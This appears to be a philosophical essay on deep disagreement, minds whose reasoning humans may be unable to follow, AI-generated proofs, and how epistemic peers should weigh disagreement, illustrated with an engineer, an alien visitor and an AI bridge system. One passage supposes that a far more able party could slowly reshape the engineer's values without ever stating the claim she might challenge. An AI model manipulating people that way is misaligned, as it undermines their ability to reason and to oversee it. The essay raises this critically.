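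It's also unclear how much two sides must disagree about for their disagreement to be deep. Fogelin believed that whole systems of belief and ways of living lie behind a deep disagreement, but Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, suggests that a single proposition can be enough. Melchior would drop the term "deep disagreement" because Fogelin coined it, so the rival accounts have no everyday concept to capture. Philosophers could instead study disagreements about hinges and disagreements about principles separately.

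### Building common ground

Lugg's main reply is that people can move towards common ground as they argue, not only fall back on it. Each side can bring out hidden strengths in its own view and hidden weaknesses in the other's, and may discover that it was wrong about something it had taken for granted. He considered reasoning a skill, like riding a bicycle, rather than the application of rules. People have also argued about abortion and quotas for years, sometimes very well, which counts against the claim that the conditions for argument don't exist. In 1986 Lugg saw no satisfactory way to settle the dispute about quotas, but he thought the two sides were moving towards a position both could live with. He didn't guarantee that argument would always produce agreement.

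Turner and Wright, in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, object that building the background for argument is not itself argument. In one of their examples, students find their professor's door open and a steaming cup of coffee on her desk, and conclude that she'll be back soon. This is a good argument for anyone who knows that coffee cools and doesn't appear by itself, along with an unlimited number of similar things. Someone who knew none of this would need an education rather than another reason. Turner and Wright accept that people often reach a new understanding in local disputes, such as whether to spend public money on a football stadium, but those people already shared a great deal.

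The objection is less pessimistic than Fogelin's thesis, because Turner and Wright regard education and experience as rational ways to change one's mind. Still, the difference between arguing and educating matters when the parties are unequal. In an argument, either party may be the one who needs to learn, whereas teaching usually begins with someone deciding who the pupil is. If the visitor offered the engineer ten years of lessons in its way of thinking, she might reasonably ask why it shouldn't take lessons from her.

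### Evidence and suspended judgement

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman denies that framework propositions are special. A person's evidence supports a proposition, counts against it or is neutral, whether the proposition is "groups have moral claims" or a baseball result. Suppose two people disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and each has an equally good encyclopaedia that supports their answer. Both should suspend judgement until they learn more. Feldman says this resolves their disagreement, even though it doesn't settle who won.

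Feldman thinks a disagreement can be rationally resolved whenever the parties could exchange arguments and evidence that *should* bring them to the same attitude, even if they are too stubborn to adopt it. Continued disagreement about abortion therefore doesn't prove Fogelin right. A defender of Fogelin might answer that framework propositions determine what counts as evidence. Feldman replies that people can also discuss what supports what, and suspend judgement about that if they find no basis for choosing.

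*Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) mainly objects that agreement reached by suspending judgement can be empty. If one person believes that groups have moral claims and another believes that they don't, then after suspending judgement they agree only that groups either do or don't. They could have agreed on that before exchanging any arguments. Fogelin wanted to know whether argument could lead people to an agreement they could act on.

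Suspending judgement about a hinge would also be far more disruptive than suspending it about baseball. If the engineer suspended judgement about whether testimony is ever reliable, she would have to do the same about the grade of steel in the bridge, the year it opened and her own date of birth. Feldman could say that she has plenty of evidence for trusting testimony and needn't suspend judgement just because somebody disagrees. But much of that evidence is itself testimony, so it wouldn't persuade someone who gave testimony no weight.

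### Shared procedures instead of shared beliefs

Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, argues that the parties don't need to share any beliefs about the topic if they understand some of each other's words and conduct the argument properly. They have to defend their beliefs when challenged, respond rationally to evidence, let each other speak and object, and be sincere. They also need the skill to find out where they disagree. In one of Phillips's examples, James denies that God exists, meaning a creator, while Aretha insists that God exists, meaning a spirit that unifies the universe. Both believe in the spirit and neither believes in a creator, so they could argue for years without noticing that they agree.

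Phillips thinks people can argue even if they don't accept the same way of settling a dispute. A man who has found errors in other books from the same publisher may challenge the baseball record book, and the argument can then turn to whether that book is reliable. On this view, a lack of shared beliefs makes argument slow and difficult, but not impossible in principle. Two doctors with very different ethical beliefs and a few minutes to decide about a patient may have to stop arguing, but only because they have run out of time.

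The strongest objection comes from Barris (2018). *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity* argues that Fogelin's critics overlook how his point applies to the tools of argument they rely on. Henry and Richard could both promise to respond rationally to the evidence, and Henry would then cite the Bible as evidence. This is a serious problem for Phillips's requirement about evidence but a smaller one for the others, since Henry and Richard can presumably agree on what counts as letting someone finish a sentence. Barris also claims that parties to a deep disagreement are literally unintelligible to each other. That seems too strong, for a reason close to Davidson's. If neither could understand the other at all, nobody could say what they disagreed about.

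### Changing hinges indirectly

Pritchard agrees with Wittgenstein that it's no use attacking a hinge directly. But he thinks that all of a person's hinges express one underlying commitment, the "über hinge commitment", that she is not radically mistaken in her beliefs. Her other beliefs determine which hinges this commitment produces. Wittgenstein, for example, could take it for granted that he had never been to the moon. In an age of routine space travel, people might have to think about it, as Pritchard does about Norwich. He is fairly sure that he has never been there, but he might have passed through on a childhood holiday.

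Reasons can change a person's ordinary beliefs, and enough of these changes may eventually change their hinges. Pritchard therefore recommends a "side-on" approach, in which each party starts from common ground and tries to change the beliefs around the other's hinge. He expects this to be slow, and warns that it may change the person who tries it. He thinks some common ground is always available, because people whose hinges had nothing in common couldn't understand each other.

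Ranalli objects to theories of this type because, if hinges lie outside rational evaluation, no exchange of reasons can justify a hinge or its denial, and Fogelin's pessimism seems to follow. Pritchard's indirect route is meant to avoid this, but its last step is puzzling. Suppose Henry changes his mind, for good reasons, about rocks, floods and radiocarbon dating, and then finds that he no longer takes a young earth for granted. Reasons helped to cause the change, yet on Pritchard's account they don't directly support his new hinge. One could still call the whole process rational, since it would be stranger if the old hinge survived after Henry had given up everything around it. The common ground may also be irrelevant to the dispute. For example, Henry and Richard both take it for granted that they have hands, but this doesn't help them date a fossil.

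### A visitor with different standards

Suppose the visitor at the bridge uses the engineer's logic and learns from observation, but gives no weight to testimony. Or suppose it accepts testimony but gives no weight to individuals' interests. Whether the engineer could argue with it depends on how much the two must share to have an argument. Some authors state no minimum, so some entries in this table are inferences from their arguments.

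| Author | Minimum that the parties must share |
|---|---|
| Fogelin | Many beliefs and preferences relevant to the topic, and a procedure for settling disputes about it |
| Turner and Wright | Enough understanding and competence for a brief reason to be convincing |
| Lugg | A starting point for discussion and some skill in reasoning, but no agreed way of settling the issue |
| Feldman | The ability to compare evidence and adjust their beliefs to it |
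| Phillips | Some word meanings, the procedural commitments, and the skill to locate the disagreement |
| Pritchard | Enough beliefs and hinges to be intelligible to each other |

The first example is a disagreement about testimony. The engineer says that inspectors measured the crack at 12 millimetres in spring, and the visitor now measures it at 20. If the inspectors were right, the crack has grown, but the visitor does not count their report as evidence. Both accounts would class this as a deep disagreement, because "Testimony is reliable" appears on a list of hinges that Ranalli quotes and is also a very basic principle about evidence.

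Even so, the engineer could ask the inspectors to report the lengths of 40 other cracks and let the visitor measure each one. If 38 of the reports were accurate, a being that learns from observation should expect the next to be accurate too. It might then treat the inspectors as it would a good barometer. That is less than trusting them as informants, but it would let the visitor accept the spring measurement as evidence. This defence of testimony isn't circular, because the visitor would have checked the reports for itself.

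If the visitor refused to draw any conclusion from the forty cracks, she could ask how it had learned her language. Ranalli mentions Davidson's argument that interpreting speakers requires justified trust in what they say. If Davidson is right, the visitor must already have relied on people's truthfulness to learn their words, and its refusal would begin to look stubborn rather than deep. The argument has limits, because people who are right about a lorry in front of them may be careless about old measurements or lie when money is at stake.

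The interests of individuals are harder to argue about. Suppose the visitor belongs to a species that lives in colonies, and cares only about the town as a whole. The visitor and the engineer agree that the bridge has a one-in-fifty chance of falling this month, that a collapse would kill about six people, and that closing the bridge would reduce the town's trade. She wants to close it, but the visitor wants to keep it open because it thinks a town of 40,000 can easily spare six people. This resembles Fogelin's dispute about quotas but is more extreme, since supporters of quotas don't deny that individuals matter. On the account based on epistemic principles, the disagreement might not count as deep, because the two agree about the evidence.

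Phillips would have the engineer ask the visitor for its grounds. The visitor may believe that humans, like its own kind, have no plans or pains apart from those of the colony, and she could show that this is false. But it might accept everything she said about human lives and still give no weight to any individual life. The procedures would then have helped them find where they disagree without giving either a reason to change position.

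On Feldman's view, both might have to treat whether individuals matter as an open question. Henderson's complaint about empty agreement seems too harsh here, because this would be a large concession from a visitor that had been certain six deaths counted for nothing. But it wouldn't tell them how to weigh a possible wrong to six people against a definite loss of trade, and they have to decide about the traffic by evening. Lugg might suggest a position both could accept, such as banning lorries. That could be a sensible compromise, but neither side would have been persuaded.

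The engineer could also argue from the visitor's own concerns. If people move away from towns where bridges collapse, closing the bridge protects the town. Hitchcock notes that people can support the same policy for incompatible reasons, as a feminist and an evangelical Christian may both want to ban prostitution. Phillips would allow this argument as long as the engineer didn't pretend to share the visitor's reason. But the agreement would be fragile, because the visitor would want to reopen the bridge if it learned that nobody was likely to leave.

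Pritchard's approach might work better over time, for example if the visitor lived with a family in the town. But the visitor could also use it on the engineer, and a far more able party would probably be better at it. Over several months the visitor might change what the engineer believed about towns, trade and grief until she cared less about individuals, without ever saying that they don't matter, so she would never have had a chance to challenge that claim.

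Fogelin's conclusion carries a similar risk, because a party that decides a disagreement is deep may feel free to stop giving reasons. Hitchcock, who heard Fogelin present his paper in 1983, thought at the time that abortion was wrong, and he resented the implication that he was somebody to persuade rather than to reason with. Drawing on work by a health care ethics consultant, he argues that nobody ever knows that the resources of argument have run out, so the depth of a disagreement never justifies giving up on reasons. The engineer can sign the closure order this evening without concluding that the visitor is beyond argument, and resume the discussion in the morning.

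## Reasoning too advanced for humans to follow

Two parties could share a logic and agree about evidence, yet one might still be unable to follow the other's reasoning. Suppose the visitor at the bridge reached its conclusion about the girder by reasoning that no human could ever grasp. It could tell the engineer what it had concluded, but not why, so she would have nothing to challenge except the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether any mind could have reasons like that.

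### Nagel and McGinn on the limits of thought

Nagel used his example of people who never develop past the mental age of nine against Davidson, but he was also attacking the broader view that people could conceive of anything that exists. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates that view roughly as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, there could be someone who counts as one of us and conceives that it exists. To count as one of us, a being must have mental capacities not much greater or smaller than Nagel's own. Without a restriction like this, the view would have little content, since a being of any intelligence could count as one of us.

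Nagel imagined that one of the nine-year-olds, "Realist junior", wonders whether there are things that he and others like him could never understand. A philosopher among them might call this suggestion empty because nobody can say what the things are. The philosopher would be wrong, since relativity is one of them. Nagel saw no reason why the same objection should be any better when adults make it about minds more advanced than their own.

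Nagel's example of nine-year-olds who could never learn more is a good argument that people can make sense of a limit without knowing what lies beyond it. It doesn't show that adult humans have such a limit, because Nagel stipulated the limit in his example.

Colin McGinn went further in 1989 and named a problem he thought humans could not solve, which is how the brain gives rise to consciousness. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and those things are real even though the rat cannot grasp them. McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that humans cannot form a concept of it. People are acquainted with consciousness through introspection and with the brain through the senses,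 but neither gives them access to both. Another kind of mind might find the link between the two quite ordinary.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects all such limits on human understanding. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that if brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If brains are supposed to lack something else, Deutsch thinks the claim amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to belief in the supernatural.

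Part of this relies on the fact that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it and enough time and tape. A patient human with a pencil can do the same. If the visitor's brain is a physical system that a computer could simulate, a human could in principle carry out every step of the visitor's thinking by hand.

But a person can carry out the steps without understanding them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle's critics reply that the whole system of man and book might understand Chinese, but few of them think that the man does. Nagel's nine-year-olds could likewise learn to follow a Turing machine's rules, which are simpler than those of many board games. With enough paper they could carry out any computation a physicist can, but they still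 wouldn't understand relativity.

Deutsch thinks that understanding needs more than a universal computer. It also needs a program that can create explanations, which he thinks humans have. He would probably say that Nagel's people are impossible because anyone who can create some explanations can create the rest. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the universality of computation. We would also need an argument that a program able to form the concepts of "girder" and "gravity" could form every other useful concept. The comparison with the supernatural isn't such an argument, since Nagel could agree that everything has an explanation and add that some explanations are available only to other minds.

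*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* also includes the objections that a truly universal machine has unlimited memory and that nobody can wipe a human brain and reprogram it. Some inborn structure, like the one Noam Chomsky proposed for language, might therefore permanently limit the concepts humans can form. In a national literacy survey, over a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people can't reliably total a bank deposit slip. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch can attribute such failures to poor schooling or lack of interest, but this makes his claim hard to test.

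A difference in speed alone can be enormous. Someone who wrote one symbol a second for eighty years, without sleeping, would write about 2.5 billion symbols, and an ordinary laptop can perform that many operations in a few seconds. A computer could carry out reasoning that long for her, but she would have only the result, not the reasons for it, unless somebody found a version short enough for her to follow.

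A person might be unable to follow a greater mind's argument because it is too long to read, because it needs concepts she lacks but could learn, or because it needs concepts no human could ever have. Both sides tend not to distinguish these barriers. Deutsch's computers would mainly help with length, and McGinn's cognitive closure concerns only the concepts no human could have.

### Arguments too long to read

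The four-colour theorem is the result that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes the strategy behind proofs of the theorem. Mathematicians assume that some map needs a fifth colour and consider the smallest such map. They list arrangements of regions, at least one of which must occur in that map. They then show that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that if four colours are enough for the map without it, they are enough for the whole map. Four colours must be enough for the map without the arrangement, because it is smaller than the smallest map that needs five. They are therefore enough for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption.

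A careful reader can follow that outline in a few minutes, but not the list of arrangements. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed 1,482 arrangements in 1976 and had a computer check them. A 1997 proof needed 633. The latest proof, from March 2026, uses 8,202 but provides a much faster method of colouring maps.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and be convinced by the reasoning alone. Nobody had done this for the computer's part of the new proof, so Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment, running the computer. He compared this with a story about Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon proves his early results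 but later announces some that are too complicated for the others to follow, and they start writing "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, though people have much better evidence that computers are reliable. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how the dispute came to involve Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and they think that some of the supposed problems can be dissolved.

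A proof that people can check in full can still be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a short, elegant proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake for eleven years.

In 2026, proofs that nobody had followed became common. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) describes OpenAI's release on 6 October of 722 AI-generated manuscripts, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, compared the proof to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" in a message quoted in *The Mathocalypse*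 (Aaronson, 2026).

Some of the difficulty came from bad writing. TheHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a report that someone had asked the AI model Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and gotten one.

Experts have since worked through at least one AI-generated proof of a major conjecture. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that if a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables takes values between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, then at least one variable must substantially influence its value. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof found with an internal Claude model. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) reports that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a system in which software checks every step, and that human experts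 had also gone over and understood it. Four researchers had already written an exposition, though Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, was a more extreme case. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the written version was about 60,000 pages long, and Alpöge said his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said, "At the minute, we don't even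 know why the theorem is true."

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should contain ideas that people can grasp and share, and should let a mathematician believe the result without trusting anyone else. DeMillo and Lipton call the October manuscripts dead artefacts, because a theorem joins mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. These criticisms are fair in that the proofs hadn't yet given anyone this understanding, but "dead" and "empty" suggest that they never could. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter version. Even its readable edition, at 300,000 lines, was under 2% of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the roughly 76,000-line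 compact edition passed the same kinds of machine check.

Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. By 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages but still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and describes them using established concepts such as theta lifts and Galois representations. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a piece quoting the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Humans developed that mathematics, though few people know all of it. The proof also contains new ideas, but most of the difficulty so far seems to come from its length and breadth.

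DeMillo and Lipton's better point is that human attention is limited. Four researchers can work through one proof in a few weeks, but hundreds of proofs may wait for years, and a faster machine could make the backlog grow indefinitely.

People can still challenge the reasons in an argument that is too long to keep in mind all at once. A number theorist can choose any line of the Riemann proof and find out what justifies it. If the bridge system's forecast depended on 40,000 small considerations, the engineer could likewise question any one of them. But she would need help finding the few that mattered, and if the system gave that help, it would be choosing which of its own reasons she examined.

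### Concepts that people could learn

A reader may also be unable to follow a short argument because they lack one of its concepts. A medieval merchant who was good at arithmetic could read a one-page calculus proof many times without understanding it, though a few months of lessons might be enough. If a greater mind has concepts that humans have never formed, humans may be able to learn some of them too.

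Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's neural network, which they found by comparing the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected. They kept a concept only if it seemed to be missing from human games and they could teach it to another neural network through examples.

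They then worked with four top grandmasters. Each first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better after studying the solutions.

Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. The researchers had also discarded the concepts they couldn't teach to another network, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Still, it is some evidence that people can learn part of what a superhuman system has discovered for itself.

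The grandmasters learned from examples, without definitions. A player who has learned to find the right move this way may not be able to say why it is right, or to dispute AlphaZero's evaluation of a position when that evaluation is wrong. To argue, the learner must also be able to use the concept in an objection. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world. An ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same positions, and would then have had to ask a grandmaster to explain.

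### Concepts beyond human reach

McGinn's examples may not show that any concept is beyond human reach. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that he tries to prove that humans can't reach a true theory of consciousness but shows only that they would have trouble grasping it psychologically. Quantum mechanics illustrates the difference. Physicists can state the theory, derive predictions from it and find mistakes in one another's calculations, though many say they can't picture what it describes. If the visitor's theory of metal were like that, the engineer could argue about it even while finding it bizarre.

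Failure to understand an argument is weak evidence that it is beyond human understanding, because the failure can have many other causes. The argument may be long, badly written or badly taught, or the person may have given up too soon. It may also be wrong or meaningless, in which case the non-human intelligence doesn't understand it either. Sometimes there may be no insight to find. Since 1852, people have wanted a simple reason why four colours are enough for any map. The graph theorist Carsten Thomassen, who worked on the latest proof, told Quanta Magazine that he would never stop thinking about a proof without a computer. Perhaps no short proof exists for any mind. Kurt Gödel pointed out in the 1930s that a formal system can have theorems whose shortest proofs within it are enormously long.

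Better evidence for closure would have to rule out these explanations. Suppose the visitors have a theory that predicts when girders will fail far more accurately than any human method, and they correct one another's reasoning about it, so there is evidently something to understand. Their young learn the theory in a week, so length isn't the obstacle. The visitors then spend thirty years teaching it to gifted human children, who learn everything else the visitors teach but make no progress with this. Finally, psychologists identify a limit on how humans form concepts and use it to correctly predict which of the visitors' other theories people will fail to learn.

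All this would make closure likely but would not prove it, because the next child might succeed. Humans have roughly this kind of evidence about chimpanzees, which have learned many signs from human teachers but no physics. In that case, however, humans understand the physics and know the chimpanzees. If humans were the pupils, they would depend partly on the visitors' word that the lessons were good and the theory made sense. Whether they should rely on the visitors is a separate question.

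Even then, closure would apply only to a particular concept, not to everything the visitor said. If it called the girder "vorrel" and no human could learn what that meant, the engineer could still ask what a vorrel girder does under load and challenge any contradiction in the answers.

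## Equal judgement: what peers should do when they disagree

Two parties may follow every step of each other's reasoning and still disagree. Suppose the engineer and the artificial system have reviewed the strain readings, the rust and the repair records together. She still believes that the bridge must close today, and the system still forecasts that it will be safe for another month. Suppose, for now, that the system's track record is no better than hers. Its forecast is then some evidence that she has made a mistake. Epistemologists disagree about how much this should change her belief, and about what makes someone an epistemic peer.

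### Definitions of an epistemic peer

The philosopher Gary Gutting used the term "peers" in 1982 for people who are alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and other intellectual virtues. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, kept that condition and added that peers must be equally familiar with the evidence and arguments. Adam Elga replaced both conditions, saying that you count someone as a peer about a claim if, before thinking it through, you expect that the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement about it.

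Two equally gifted engineers are peers in Gutting's sense even if only one of them has climbed up to look at the crack. They aren't peers in Kelly's sense, which also requires that they have studied the same evidence. A colleague who meets both of Kelly's conditions may still have been wrong in most of his past disputes with the engineer about welds. In that case, she shouldn't count him as a peer about welds in Elga's sense.

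The bridge system doesn't have the same evidence as the engineer, and it isn't clear that software can be honest or thorough in the way a person is. But if each has proved right in half of their past disagreements, she could still count it as a peer in Elga's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) notes that peers don't have to match in every respect, because one party's advantage in evidence may make up for the other's in time or background knowledge.

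The encyclopedia also distinguishes likelihood peers, who are about equally likely to judge a claim correctly, from conditional peers, who would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed. In its example, someone thinks Taylor is about as likely as he is to judge correctly whether global warming is happening. But he is so confident it is happening that he would be 95% sure Taylor was wrong if she denied it.

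Much of this difference can come from the word "about". Suppose one judge is right 99.9% of the time and another 99%, and their mistakes are independent. They are nearly equal overall, but when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the better judge is right about 91% of the time. If their overall chances of being right were exactly equal, each would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed, so they would be conditional peers too.

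### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One works out in his head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. The two have divided many bills this way, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and both feel as confident as usual. Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely.

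This is a conciliatory view, which holds that a peer's disagreement should move you towards the peer's opinion. Elga defends a strict version called the equal weight view. Steadfast views allow at least one peer to remain as confident as before.

Christensen compares the friends to two watches of the same make and age, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. Wearing one of the watches is no reason to trust it more than the other. Elga adds an argument about repeated disagreements. Suppose the engineer gave herself a 70% chance of being right every time she disagreed with an equally good colleague. After a hundred disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right about seventy times and was the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the answers.

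Conciliation still allows a peer to dismiss an absurd answer. If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen would hardly change his mind. His rule is to set aside the disputed reasoning when judging who has probably made the mistake. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. The engineer could likewise dismiss a forecast that the crack would shrink over the winter, however good the system's record was.

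Kelly defends a steadfast view. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and one concludes that the bridge is dangerous while the other concludes that it isn't. The first thinks the second has misjudged the evidence, and Kelly asks why this shouldn't count as a relevant difference between them. She can think this without thinking she is the better judge in general, just as a chess player can sometimes easily beat an opponent of equal skill. On this view, what each peer should believe typically depends on who actually judged the evidence correctly.

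Kelly also points out that whether anyone actually disagrees can be an accident. A tyrant might kill everyone who held a certain view, but the arguments for it would be as good as before. Artificial systems make it easy to add dissenters instead, since a company could run ten thousand copies of a model that all disagreed with the engineer. She would have no more reason to doubt herself than if one copy had disagreed. But a conciliatory philosopher can accept this too, because the copies haven't judged the question independently.

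The difficulty with Kelly's view is that the peer who made the mistake also thinks the other one did. Christensen observes that before doing the sum, each friend would have admitted that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to be wrong. Each also knew that they would have a calculation in mind that seemed convincing, so having one gives neither of them a new reason to favour their own answer. Kelly may be right about what the evidence supports, but that doesn't settle how confident someone should be when she can't be sure she has read it correctly.

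Conciliation also has an uncomfortable consequence. Intelligent, well-informed people disagree about most questions in politics and philosophy, so a strict conciliationist might have to suspend judgement on nearly all of them, including whether conciliation is correct. In a simple case like the bill, both sides would advise the friends to use a calculator, but they differ over how confident each friend should be until then.

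That interim confidence matters in the bridge case because no quick check will settle the question by evening. The engineer can suspend judgement about whether the girder will hold, but she still has to decide whether to close the bridge, since doing nothing leaves it open. Even if the disagreement reduced her confidence that the bridge would fall this month from 90% to 50%, she should close it.

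### How much a disagreement should move you

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the change in an idealised case. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions independently, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If you are right with probability *p* and the other judge with probability *q*, the chance that you are right when you disagree is

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

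The top line is the chance that only you are right, and the bottom line is the chance that you and your peer disagree. The table gives the expected results over 100 questions if you are right 80% of the time.

| Other judge's reliability | Both right | Only you right | Only the other right | Both wrong | Chance that you are right if you disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 50% |
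| 95% | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 | about 17% |

You should be undecided when you disagree with a judge as good as yourself. If the other judge is right 95% of the time, you are probably wrong, even though you are right about most questions. Agreement should raise your confidence, because when two judges who are each right 80% of the time agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94%.

The starting odds matter as well. Suppose nine in ten cracks of this kind are harmless, and both judges are 80% reliable on harmless and dangerous cracks alike. If the engineer calls this one dangerous and the system calls it harmless, their verdicts cancel out, and the chance that it is harmless stays at 90%. The engineer is therefore probably wrong about this crack, even though she is as good a judge as the system.

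### Uneven ability

A single figure for reliability is often misleading when one party isn't human. People's skills tend to go together in familiar ways, so an engineer who can calculate stresses can usually also notice that a gauge has come loose. Artificial systems don't always follow this pattern, as the survey about AI reviews of conference papers suggested.

Suppose the bridge system is right 95% of the time overall. It could be right 99% of the time when its gauges work, which they do in nine cases out of ten, and only 59% of the time when one is loose. If the engineer is right 80% of the time either way, she will be right in about 74% of their disagreements when a gauge is loose, compared with the 17% calculated from the system's overall figure. Elga's definition allows for this because it depends on how likely each party is to be right given the circumstances of the disagreement.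 But to apply it here, she has to know that the gauge is loose and that loose gauges make the system so much less reliable.

With a human colleague, she could often guess which circumstances mattered, since she knows what it is like to be tired or rushed. She would have no such experience to help her guess what confuses an extraterrestrial. A long record of its past judgements would help, provided the record included enough cases like the present one.

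### Shared errors

The arithmetic also depends on the judges making their mistakes independently. An LLM and an engineer may have learned from the same handbooks. If the handbooks underestimate how fast cracks grow in cold weather, both may wrongly call the bridge safe.

Suppose two judges are each right 80 times in 100, but are both wrong 12 times, instead of the 4 expected if their errors were independent. When they disagree, each still has a 50% chance of being right. When they agree, they are right in only 72 of 84 cases, or about 86%. Between equals, then, shared errors mainly make agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

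The effect is large when all the judges are LLMs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli took the majority's label as correct. Each model was right between 64% and 72% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model (71.8%).

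Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

independent ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to about 2.2. For exact copies that always make the same mistakes, φ is 1 and the formula gives one vote, however many copies there are. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

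The corresponding figures for human annotators were about 4 to 6 votes across three sets of questions. The comparison somewhat favours humans, because human opinion also determined the correct answers. If the models all read an ambiguous sentence in a defensible way that most people didn't, Kohli's method counts this as a shared mistake. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also old.

Newer models may not be more independent, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with a different kind of automated judge and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. Its data could not separate the possible causes, which include shared assumptions from training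 and a tendency to read instructions too literally.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that looking for contradictions in the judges' answers fails to expose shared errors when those errors are consistent with one another. If every system consulted about the bridge uses the same wrong figure for the strength of the steel, their forecasts may be perfectly consistent, and somebody would have to test the steel to find the mistake.

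### When related questions are also in dispute

Elga answers the worry that we would have to suspend judgement on everything by arguing that people with opposed views on a controversial issue are seldom peers about it. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, when it is permissible to withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it.

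Elga thinks that if Ann also set aside her views on all the related questions, she would remove so much of her moral outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she considered Beth. She might still think highly of Beth's arithmetic, but she would need some of the opinions she had set aside to decide whether people who are good at arithmetic are also good at ethics.

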